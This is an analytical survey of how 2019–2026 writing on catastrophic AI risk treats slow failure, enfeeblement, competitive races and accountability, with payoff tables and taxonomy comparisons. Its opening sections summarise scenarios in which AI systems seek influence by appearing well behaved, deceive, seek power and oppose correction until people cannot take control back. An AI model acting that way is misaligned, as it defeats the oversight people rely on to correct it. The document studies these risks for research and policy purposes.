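# Enfeeblement, competitive pressure and accountability gaps in catastrophic AI risk taxonomies, 2023–2024

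## Slow failure from AI before 2023

Slow failure is a catastrophe that people reach through many small steps, each of which looks acceptable at the time, without a single moment when machines seize power. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), these steps mostly involve delegating decisions. For example, a company benefits from letting software choose its suppliers, or a police force benefits from letting a model decide where officers go. The worry is that after enough such steps, people can no longer steer the result or take the decisions back. Between 2019 and 2021, a few researchers developed this idea as an alternative to the more familiar picture of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. Broad surveys of AI risk adopted much of their account in 2023 and 2024.

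Four terms recur in this literature. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers, its users or society want. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something people care about. The number of reported crimes, for example, is a proxy for public safety, but it can stop reflecting safety when someone tries hard to lower it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, so a world whose people survive but can never again decide their own future would count as an existential catastrophe. A collective action problem arises when each actor's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them. In overfishing, the textbook case, every boat gains by catching more, but together the boats ruin the fishery.

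### Christiano's two stories

Several later writers started from *What failure looks like*, a 2019 blog post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which describes failure in two parts. The first part distinguishes goals that can be pursued by trial and error from goals that cannot. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, because a vote is easy to count and comes soon. Trial and error does not work in this way for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice. The helper has to understand why the advice is good instead. Machine learning searches through huge numbers of strategies for those that score well, so it makes persuasion much easier but helps far less with giving good advice.

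In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", society gets better and better at whatever it can measure. Companies pursue profit as a proxy for value to their customers, and eventually do so through manipulation and the capture of regulators. Police forces aim for fewer complaints and a stronger feeling of security, and eventually achieve both by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people notice and fix the proxies. As the system grows more complex, this becomes too hard for human reasoning and is left to trial and error, which again needs something easy to measure. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a time. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

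The other part, "going out with a bang", concerns systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that sought influence and understood its situation would also score well, because good work is a sensible way to gain influence, so the score alone cannot distinguish it from a system with the intended goal. Christiano did not know how often such systems would arise. He thought they might be common because influence is useful for a great many goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes successful systems gradually, and it may produce roughly the right behaviour before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

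If influence-seeking systems did emerge, they would be hard to remove, because giving more power to systems that seem well behaved rewards the appearance of good behavior. They would stay useful and look harmless until the world depended on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. That failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In a quieter version, there is no visible disaster, but military leaders one day issue an order and no person or machine carries it out.

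Both parts assume that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its makers want. In the world of proxies, systems do their assigned jobs extremely well, but people specified those jobs badly. Influence-seekers do their jobs only while doing so benefits them. Ben Pace's summary of the discussion around the post (2020) labels the two parts "loss of control" and "enemy action". Some readers disliked the word "enemy" because, in the story, developers train such systems by accident and the systems do not hate people. Another reader argued that the systems in the world of proxies are not narrow or passive tools either. The boundary between the two parts is not sharp, since Christiano sees no clean line between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy.

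The slow story has a gap in it, which Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, tried to fill. It does not have AI systems killing everyone. So it describes an existential catastrophe only if people cannot climb back out, and the original post says little about why they could not. Clarke offers five mechanisms:

- Competition pushes each company or government to use AI on short-term goals even when some of them see the long-term harm.
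- People who profit from the systems lobby against restraint.
- It stays unclear for a long time whether the new arrangement is bad at all.
- Society comes to depend on the systems and cannot function without them.
- The systems themselves oppose correction.

Competition, lobbying and ambiguity explain why people would keep going, but only dependency and opposition could make the situation permanent. The researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, found those last two the most convincing.

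Clarke also looked for precedents, and the one Shah liked best was the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns, trade with the British left people better off at first, and the British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and conflict. The parallel fits the early steps better than the ending, because the British were a rival power with purposes of their own and so resemble influence-seekers more than a badly chosen metric. Shah also questioned the example of predictive policing, where Clarke had treated biased algorithms as a case of proxies beating real goals. Shah argued that people might on reflection prefer a biased algorithm with less crime to biased officers with more. Clarke accepted this, but added that the decision should also count the risk of entrenching the algorithm. A proxy can therefore be an improvement at every step, which makes the slow-failure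 story hard to test while it is happening.

### From bad goals to bad incentives

Competition is a source of risk in Clarke's list whatever goals the AI systems have. A month before Christiano's post, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had already made this idea part of a general category in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts, they observed, sorted AI risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain, the person or system that directly causes the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the environment and incentives in which people make decisions, or when existing incentives shape how people build and use the technology. A danger has a structural cause if it would stay much the same even if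 one person behaved better. With an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and one prominent interpretation holds that this helped to start and widen the war, even though the trains ran as intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. Their AI example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress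 a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

The crash is good evidence that incentives can lie behind what looks like a technical accident. It fits the avalanche analogy less well, because one engineer who refused to switch off the brake might have prevented that death. It does support the claim that other teams under the same pressures will make similar trade-offs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that regulators and courts can change such incentives within a country, but that no equivalent authority exists between countries, so structural risks call for collective action.

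*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) brought this way of thinking to technical AI research. The report sorts twenty-nine research directions by how they might affect human survival. Its central concept is prepotence. An AI technology is prepotent if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even by unanimous agreement. The definition does not require human-level intelligence or anything resembling an agent with a plan, just as a virus does not need to be smarter than a large animal to kill it.

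Most safety research had studied one person, or one unified institution, delegating to one AI system. Critch and Krueger argue that this arrangement would not last, because outsiders would want a share in any powerful system, its makers would disagree over how to use it, and competitors would copy it. Many people would soon be delegating to many systems, and danger could then arise even if no single group had built a dangerous system. In their example, one group runs an AI system that lacks some key ability, another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it, and the combination is prepotent. Neither group is solely responsible, and each had good reasons of its own to continue, as countries do when they keep emitting carbon.

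The report identifies hazardous social conditions behind such events, and three of them are early versions of the 2023 categories. Development races tempt teams to cut safety work. People could be displaced from the economy to the point where companies run by machines trade only with one another, leaving humanity without "trade leverage" over them. Human enfeeblement, a physical or mental weakening through reliance on AI, could leave people unable to manage the hazardous technologies they inherit.

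Critch and Krueger argue that people need very particular conditions to survive, such as breathable air, drinkable water and a narrow band of temperatures, so an unstoppable transformation of the Earth by prepotent AI would most likely be fatal unless someone took great care to prevent it. They compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet. But companies do not draw AI systems at random, and Critch and Krueger concede that the odds depend on how much coordinated effort goes into safety. They decline to estimate those odds or to predict whether people would coordinate, contrasting the quick international agreement to protect the ozone layer with the 2010 stock market "flash crash", which competing trading algorithms produced together. They recommend only that people prepare. Their report covers only human extinction, so it leaves out a large part of what slow failure came to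 mean, including futures in which people survive in a diminished state. It also mentions, but does not pursue, the case in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point along the way and never does.

Critch told the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2020 that he thought the most likely source of existential risk was the side effects of competition among many AI systems and their owners. In 2021, he described a mechanism for this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" refers to a world with several powerful actors instead of one. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same outcome no matter who carries out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person rejoins them, and it hardly matters who leads. It can be easier to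 keep one person away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group than by persuading that person.

Critch applied this to the economy through the story of the production web, a set of fully automated companies that supply one another and need no people. He told several versions of it. In one, software replaces managers before engineers, in another it replaces engineers before managers, and in a third the banks automate themselves instead of dropping out. Each version ends the same way, because competition leaves behind any company that automates less. One can describe the ending as the joint work of many actors, none of them mainly to blame, or as the result of competitive pressure that gradually shut people out. Critch holds that both descriptions are true but suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving every actor better preferences, and the second suggests lowering the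 pressure and building more cooperative ways for actors to deal with one another.

Critch's stories do not separate misalignment from structural causes as cleanly as his argument needs. The automated companies in them run on opaque learned objectives that nobody fully chose, so a reader can read the stories as misalignment with many systems instead of one. Critch goes beyond Christiano in claiming that aligning or shutting down particular systems or companies would not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the structure around them. He credits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk as an earlier version of this idea, but finds that they said too little about the feedback that keeps such processes going.

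### The statement of May 2023

Until 2023 this remained a specialists' discussion, much of it on internet forums. Then chatbots built on large language models brought AI to millions of people, and public warnings followed. In March 2023 more than a thousand technologists and researchers called for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

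The sentence deliberately does not explain how extinction would come about. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that it was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks and about remedies, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. More than 350 people signed. According to the same article, researchers sometimes stopped short of explaining how AI would cause such disruption. By the summer of 2023 there was thus a prominent agreement that the danger was serious but no shared description of it, which made a survey of the possible routes to catastrophe the obvious next thing to write.

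*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 16 June 2023) opens with the statement and sorts societal-scale risks by who is accountable for them. Critch and Russell note that few writers had attempted an exhaustive taxonomy, one that sorts every risk by a stated principle, and that most research papers on such risks had concentrated on the misalignment of a single advanced system. They also cite a joint call by Bengio and Andrew Ng to articulate concrete risks better. The statement was less than three weeks old, so it is very unlikely to have prompted the work by itself.

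Hendrycks published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* in March 2023 and, with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that June. In January 2024, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished decisive from accumulative catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. An international group of experts chaired by Bengio published the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* in May 2024 and the full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. In August 2024, MIT researchers released the *AI Risk Repository*, compiled from dozens of earlier lists. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, appeared in January 2025 and was entirely about the slow loss of human influence.

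## How the 2023 and 2024 taxonomies sort risks

Which risks a taxonomy groups together depends on what it sorts by. The 2010 flash crash, for example, belongs with other results of competition in a taxonomy sorted by cause, and with other accidents for which nobody is accountable in one sorted by blame. Slow failure is hard to place in any such taxonomy because one can describe it equally well by its cause, how it unfolds or how it ends.

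### Sorting by hazard and by cause

Enfeeblement got its best-known definition a year before the surveys of 2023. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offered AI researchers a guide to existential risk ("x-risk" for short) that borrowed its vocabulary from safety engineering. In that vocabulary a hazard is a source of danger with the potential to harm. The risk from a hazard also depends on who is exposed to it and how vulnerable they are, which the guide expresses as

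Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

The signs only indicate that the factors interact. The owner of a chemical plant can lower the risk of a leak by using milder chemicals, building far from towns or giving workers protective clothing. For an existential catastrophe, the ability to cope is zero, so the risk has no upper limit.

Hendrycks and Mazeika then list eight "speculative hazards and failure modes":

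- Weaponisation: malicious actors turn AI to destructive ends.
- Enfeeblement: know-how erodes as people delegate more and more important functions to machines, until humanity can no longer govern itself and depends on them completely.
- Eroded epistemics: misinformation and manipulative systems make people less rational.
- Proxy misspecification: strong systems exploit faulty objectives and create a world that people do not value.
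- Value lock-in: technology perpetuates the values of one powerful group, or groups get stuck in a bad equilibrium that they cannot leave.
- Emergent functionality: systems unexpectedly gain new abilities or goals as they become more competent.
- Deception: systems mislead people because misleading them often pays.
- Power-seeking: systems acquire power as a means to their goals, like Christiano's influence-seekers.

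Hendrycks and Mazeika give no principle that generates these eight and do not claim that the list is complete. At least three of them involve slow failure: enfeeblement, proxy misspecification (which covers much of Christiano's "whimper"), and the bad equilibrium in the second half of value lock-in. Enfeeblement also fits the equation in an unusual way, since it damages the ability to cope.

The list of eight leaves out competition, which appears elsewhere in the guide, where Hendrycks and Mazeika sort risks by scope. They place competitive pressure to undervalue safety among the risks of the organisation that runs a system, and an AI arms race among the risks of society as a whole. They also warn against looking for a single root cause of an accident, arguing that in systems full of feedback loops it is more useful to ask how various factors contributed.

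*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for a general audience, sorts risks into four categories by cause. Malicious use, in which people use AI to do large-scale harm, is intentional. The AI race is "environmental/structural", because competitive pressures drive people to deploy AI unsafely although this is in nobody's interest. Organisational risks are accidental and arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that develop them. The risk from rogue AIs is internal and arises from the difficulty of controlling a technology more intelligent than its makers.

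In this scheme enfeeblement is no longer a separate category but part of the discussion of the corporate race, which has a subsection on the automated economy. The rest of the chapter covers the military race and evolutionary pressures. Competition, a contributing factor in 2022, became one of four main headings in 2023. The change gives enfeeblement a cause, which the earlier list did not, and connects it to remedies. For the race as a whole, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. But people can also hand over their work for convenience, without competitive pressure, and a chapter on racing is an odd place to cover that.

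The four causes do not separate slow catastrophes from sudden ones. The AI race chapter covers the gradual automation of companies, but also a "flash war" in which automated defences escalate a false alarm before anyone can step in. Christiano had combined competition with the gaming of proxies in one slow story, but the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues puts the gaming of proxies in the chapter on rogue AIs, so the story is split across two chapters. The overview does not present the four causes as fully separate, and it has a section on the connections between them.

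### Sorting by accountability

Critch and Russell start from a harm and work back to the people behind it. Given any case in which AI technology has brought about harm on the scale of a society, they ask up to five yes-or-no questions:

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
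2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected", as when a research prototype leaks or somebody repurposes it.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected", which covers well-meant products that go wrong.
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference, where the creators tolerate harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence.
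5. Were the creators primarily state actors? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If they were, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

Critch and Russell's taxonomy takes its method from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. The engineer puts the event to avoid at the root and makes each branch test a condition. If the branches at every fork cover all the possibilities, so do the ends of the tree. Critch and Russell call their taxonomy exhaustive in this sense because every question has only two answers, so every harm must fall into one of the six types.

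Type 1 covers cases where no single group of creators is responsible. The later questions concern what the creators expected or wanted, so they make sense only if some group had expectations. Critch and Russell fault an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for presuming a unified intention, when several systems with different makers and objectives may be involved. They describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types leave something out.

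TASRA also notes that a taxonomy can be exhaustive without being useful. For example, sorting AI harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every harm but be worthless. The paper considers a taxonomy useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. It sorts risks by accountability because accountability bears on where to look for emerging risks and which policies might work.

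The tree does well on the first of those tests because it gives harms without a responsible party their own category, which a list of bad actors and faulty systems would not. It does less well at keeping slow failures together. Type 1 includes the production web, but its real-life example is the flash crash, which took minutes. Some of Critch and Russell's slowest stories belong to other types. In one, a single company sells governments an AI mediator for negotiating treaties. The software learns to keep its users engaged by settling small disputes while making the agreements between their countries ever more complicated. Governments come to depend on it, trade declines over a long period, wars become somewhat more frequent, and no country can negotiate its way out. The story has nearly every feature of slow failure, but it is Type 3 because one company built the tool and meant well. If the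 company had seen the danger and carried on, the story would be Type 4, even though the consequences for the countries would be the same.

The first question also covers only who created the technology, while the description of Type 1 covers its creation or use. The difference matters because slow failure comes largely from use. If thousands of companies handed their decisions to one product from one careful developer, the case would move on to the later types under the question but stay in Type 1 under the description. Several of the other answers depend on what counts as a "major" impact or a "substantial" risk. Every harm fits somewhere in the tree, but two people may still classify the same harm differently.

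### Sorting what others had listed

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) systematically reviewed academic work on large-scale harm from AI in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Their database search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates, and they kept 86 after three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts. They took the term "systemic risk" from the European Union's AI Act, where it means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. In finance, the term usually refers to the collapse of a whole system through linked failures.

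"A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI" (2024) lists 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. The themes of the 2023 surveys all appear, mostly as sources, though enfeeblement has no entry of its own. The sources include "dangerous development races", complex attribution of responsibility, overreliance on AI in critical sectors and limited human oversight of decisions. The risk category closest to slow failure is "irreversible change", meaning profound damage to social structures, norms and relationships that people may be unable to undo. The "governance" category concerns AI that is too complex and changes too fast to regulate well. The "control" category covers misalignment and rogue AI, so it does not obviously include a society that simply stops supervising its machines.

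Uuk and colleagues list sources separately from risks, but they do not propose the sequence this might suggest, in which a race reduces oversight and the loss of oversight becomes irreversible. Both lists are alphabetical, and the team deliberately took no position on whether any item was plausible. They conclude that systemic risks rarely have a single source and usually accumulate, more like climate change than a sudden event. This agrees with the 2023 surveys but is not fully independent support for them, because the team drew its search terms partly from the Overview and TASRA.

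Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected only documents that proposed a classification of AI risks. In April 2024 they searched the academic index Scopus and several preprint servers. Two reviewers screened the results with software that learned from their choices and moved likely matches to the top. The software initially ranked one key paper several thousand records too low, and the team found it by switching to a different model. They then followed citations in both directions and asked experts, including some whose documents they had already found, what was missing. They recorded each risk in a public database, in its author's own terms. The first version held 777 risks from 43 documents. Version 4, announced in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (December 2025), added nine documents and brought the total to 1,725 risks from 74.

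Slattery and colleagues organised this material by revising an existing taxonomy until the risks fitted into it. They had to do this twice because some authors had classified the ways in which harm comes about, such as diffusion of responsibility, while others had classified particular hazards, such as noisy training data, and neither kind of category fitted inside the other.

The causal taxonomy, adapted from Yampolskiy's, classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each category has an "other" option, but none has an option for incentives or circumstances, the kind of cause that Hendrycks and colleagues had labelled structural. A coder therefore has to attribute a competitive race to human decisions or put it under "other", where 20 per cent of all the risks ended up. Slattery and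 colleagues concede that choosing between human and AI is a simplification, since many risks emerge from their interaction.

The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the type of harm. The Repository team started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues and added competition and failures of governance, which it did not cover. The resulting taxonomy has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and the safety and limitations of AI systems. These divide into 24 subdomains, and slow failure falls mainly into three of them. "Loss of human agency and autonomy", under human-computer interaction, covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and may become "cognitively enfeebled". "Competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", which includes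 the difficulty of establishing who is liable, fall under socioeconomic and environmental harm.

| Scheme | Sorting principle | Place of slow failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022 | None stated; a list of eight hazards | Enfeeblement, with parts in proxy misspecification and value lock-in |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Kind of cause | Mostly the AI race; proxy gaming under rogue AIs |
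| Critch and Russell, 2023 | Accountability of the creators | Type 1, but also Types 3 and 4 |
| Slattery and colleagues, 2024 | Cause in one taxonomy, type of harm in the other | Loss of human agency, competitive dynamics, governance failure |
| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | Risks in one list, their sources in another | Irreversible change and governance, with races and overreliance as sources |

In the latest version of the Repository, 34 per cent of the documents (about 25) mention loss of human agency, 27 per cent (about 20) mention governance failure and 21 per cent (about 15) mention competitive dynamics. Competitive dynamics rose the most, from 12 per cent (five documents) in the first version. Loss of agency rose from 27 per cent, while governance failure fell from 32 per cent. By comparison, 63 per cent of documents mention unfair discrimination and 49 per cent mention AI that pursues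 its own goals against human ones. Few documents discuss slow failure in detail, and competitive dynamics accounts for only about 1 per cent of the individual risks in the database.

These figures measure how many authors raised a subject, since the team did not record how likely or severe any risk was. They also depend on headings, because the coders followed each author's own presentation and put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain. The 2022 guide by Hendrycks and Mazeika counts towards loss of human agency but not competitive dynamics, while the 2023 Overview counts towards competitive dynamics but not loss of human agency. Enfeeblement dropped out of the count when it moved into a subsection, so the 34 per cent probably understates how many documents discuss the subject. TASRA is also missing from that count, even though it describes a production web.

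## Competitive pressure between companies

Competitive pressure is the threat of falling behind rivals, which pushes companies or states to cut safety or hand decisions to AI. Clarke lists it first among the mechanisms behind slow failure. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that careful safety procedures delay a company's products, so rivals that skip them reach customers first and take business away. In their account, the careful company then has to speed up or shrink. It may still do some safety work, but it puts more effort into capabilities, and the industry builds very powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. They think the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe is a failure to coordinate and stop AI races, including military ones.

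The argument also depends on two conditions. First, some of the damage from haste falls on people outside the hasty company, or comes too late to affect its decisions. Otherwise the company would take the damage into account and slow down. Second, no one can hold all the companies to one standard.

### The Overview's four cases

Microsoft provides the only AI case. When it launched its AI-powered search engine, Bing, in February 2023, its chief executive Satya Nadella said, "A race starts today... we're going to move fast." Within weeks, reports emerged that the chatbot had threatened users. In an internal email, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. These remarks are good evidence that executives felt the pressure and feared delay more than defects, but weaker evidence that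 safety suffered, because Hendrycks and colleagues do not identify a test that Microsoft skipped for lack of time. The flaw was also immediately visible and did limited harm, so it was something a company can fix later.

The Ford Pinto is a better example of haste causing danger. As imports took a growing share of American car sales in the 1960s, Ford planned to design and build a new model in 25 months. It delivered the Pinto ahead of schedule, with a fuel tank near the rear bumper that could explode in a rear-end collision. People died in the fires, and a jury found Ford liable. The Boeing 737 MAX matches the argument most closely because it involved a particular rival, a rush to market and a safety failure. Boeing wanted a more fuel-efficient aircraft quickly to compete with Airbus, and it added software without adequate testing or pilot training. Two crashes within months of each other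 killed 346 people.

Bhopal fits least well as an example of competitive pressure. In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide subsidiary's pesticide plant in the Indian city, killing thousands of people and injuring up to half a million. Investigators found that the company had neglected maintenance and training to save money as profits fell. But Union Carbide was not trying to be first, and falling profits put managers under the same pressure to save whether the cause is competition, weak demand or a bad investment.

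All four cases show a hurried or cost-cutting company doing harm, but none shows a careful company losing out to a careless one. Losses of that kind are what turn one company's bad decision into a trap for the whole industry. The Overview comes closest to showing this in its history of two AI companies. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and took on a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 because it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which began with safety research and later decided that it had to sell products too. This history shows the market drawing in people who had set out to be careful, but it does not show that either company tested its models less as a result.

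### The race in numbers

In a simple game that shows the missing step, two companies, A and B, compete for a market worth 100. If both test fully or both cut testing, they split the market equally. If only one cuts testing, it gets to market first and takes 80. Each company that cuts testing also risks an accident that would discredit the whole industry, which lowers both companies' expected payoffs by 20 each. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

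| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A cuts testing** | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

If B tests fully, A does better by cutting testing (60 against 50). If B cuts testing, A also does better by cutting (10 against 0). The same holds for B, so both cut and end up with 10 each, although both could have had 50. Neither company has misjudged anything. Each gains 30 of the market by cutting testing and loses 20 to expected damage, but ignores the 20 in damage that it inflicts on the other.

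Real companies have more than two options, and they do not always know who is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for both in a model where *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on skipping precautions.

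Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Take teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the lower safety costs it ε. The gain and the cost balance when

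*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent.

Teams that know their own capability choose differently. A weak team would probably lose if it were careful, so it gives up little by gambling, while a strong team can afford precautions. If everybody's capability is public, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. The leader sets its safety at that margin divided by the enmity, because at that level the runner-up no longer gains by taking more risk to overtake it. For μ = 2, the formulas give the following risks of disaster:

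| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Extra teams lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that takes large risks is then less likely to win. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the risk can be lower if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 42 per cent in the first case and 56 per cent in the second.

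AI companies advertise their models' abilities at every release, so they are closest to the last column. OpenAI has decided to publish how well its models predict text over time, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In the model, publishing these figures would make the race more dangerous unless they were used to enforce a common limit, which is OpenAI's stated purpose.

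The model simplifies competition by assuming that one winner takes everything, the race happens once, and no customer, court or regulator steps in. Real companies release products every few months, and an accident in one round can hurt them in the next. Few managers would consider a competitor's success as bad as a disaster, so an enmity of 1 is probably too high for companies. The model still adds something to the payoff table, because its teams cut safety even though they count a disaster as a total loss to themselves.

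### Doubts about the argument

A company that cuts testing can face lawsuits, lose customers and damage its reputation. If lawsuits and lost customers raise its own expected loss in the payoff table from 20 to 35, while the loss to its rival stays the same, cutting testing alone brings 45 instead of 60, which is less than the 50 from testing fully. Cutting testing is also the worse choice if the rival cuts testing. The incentive to cut testing disappears whenever the company's own expected loss exceeds 30, the market share it could gain by doing so.

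Whether penalties are large enough to deter a company depends on the harm. Customers punish visible flaws, such as a chatbot that threatens them. The verdict against Ford came only after people had died, and a company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to account for all the damage from a large enough disaster. Harm that builds up slowly is even harder to punish, because it comes from many companies' small decisions and a court may find nobody to hold liable. Liability is therefore a good answer to the argument about competitive pressure when the harm is an ordinary product defect, but not when it is the kind of catastrophe that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

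Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage can itself be dangerous, because it can encourage the corner-cutting that people expect from a race. Such talk makes no difference in the payoff table above, where each company does better by cutting testing whatever its rival does. It matters if the payoffs change slightly. Suppose the first company to cut testing causes expected damage of 35 to each company and the second adds only 20, because the industry's reputation has already suffered. Two careful companies still get 50 each, and a company that cuts testing alone gets 45. One that stays careful while its rival cuts gets −15, and if both cut they get −5 each. Each company then prefers to be careful as long as the other is, but switches once it thinks the chance that its rival will cut testing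 is higher than one in three. With these payoffs, Nadella's announcement of a race could help to start one, and a credible promise to go slowly could prevent it.

A third doubt comes from the Overview's own chapter on organisations, which argues that disasters happen even without competition. The space race had largely faded by the time the Challenger shuttle exploded in January 1986. Chernobyl was a state project, where a poorly prepared night shift mishandled a safety test. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk after poor maintenance and a procedural error, and at least 66 people died. The race argument claims only that competition makes disasters more likely, so these cases weaken its evidence without refuting it. If disasters happen with and without rivals, the presence of a rival in the Pinto and 737 MAX cases shows little about how much competition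 contributed. Measuring its contribution would require comparing accident rates under strong and weak competition, which the Overview does not do. The Soviet cases also count against public control of general-purpose AI, one of the Overview's remedies, since a state without competitors can still run a dangerous facility badly.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that competition also has benefits, such as giving people more useful products. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that it also helps prevent a concentration of power. Both points are compatible with the argument for common safety standards, which could leave companies free to compete on everything else.

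### Company conduct in 2025 and 2026

The companies have since written the logic of the race into their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its second version of April 2025, requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, for example in helping to make biological weapons. It also covers the possibility that another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements on three conditions:

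- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to prove this.

The reasoning resembles the second version of the game, in which a second careless company adds less damage than the first. If a dangerous ability is already available without safeguards, one company's restraint protects people less. Two companies with such a rule could not keep lowering their safeguards below each other's, because each would have to stay safer than the other. But other developers might still lower their safeguards towards those of the least careful one. The rule permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards, but this is not evidence that it has done so.

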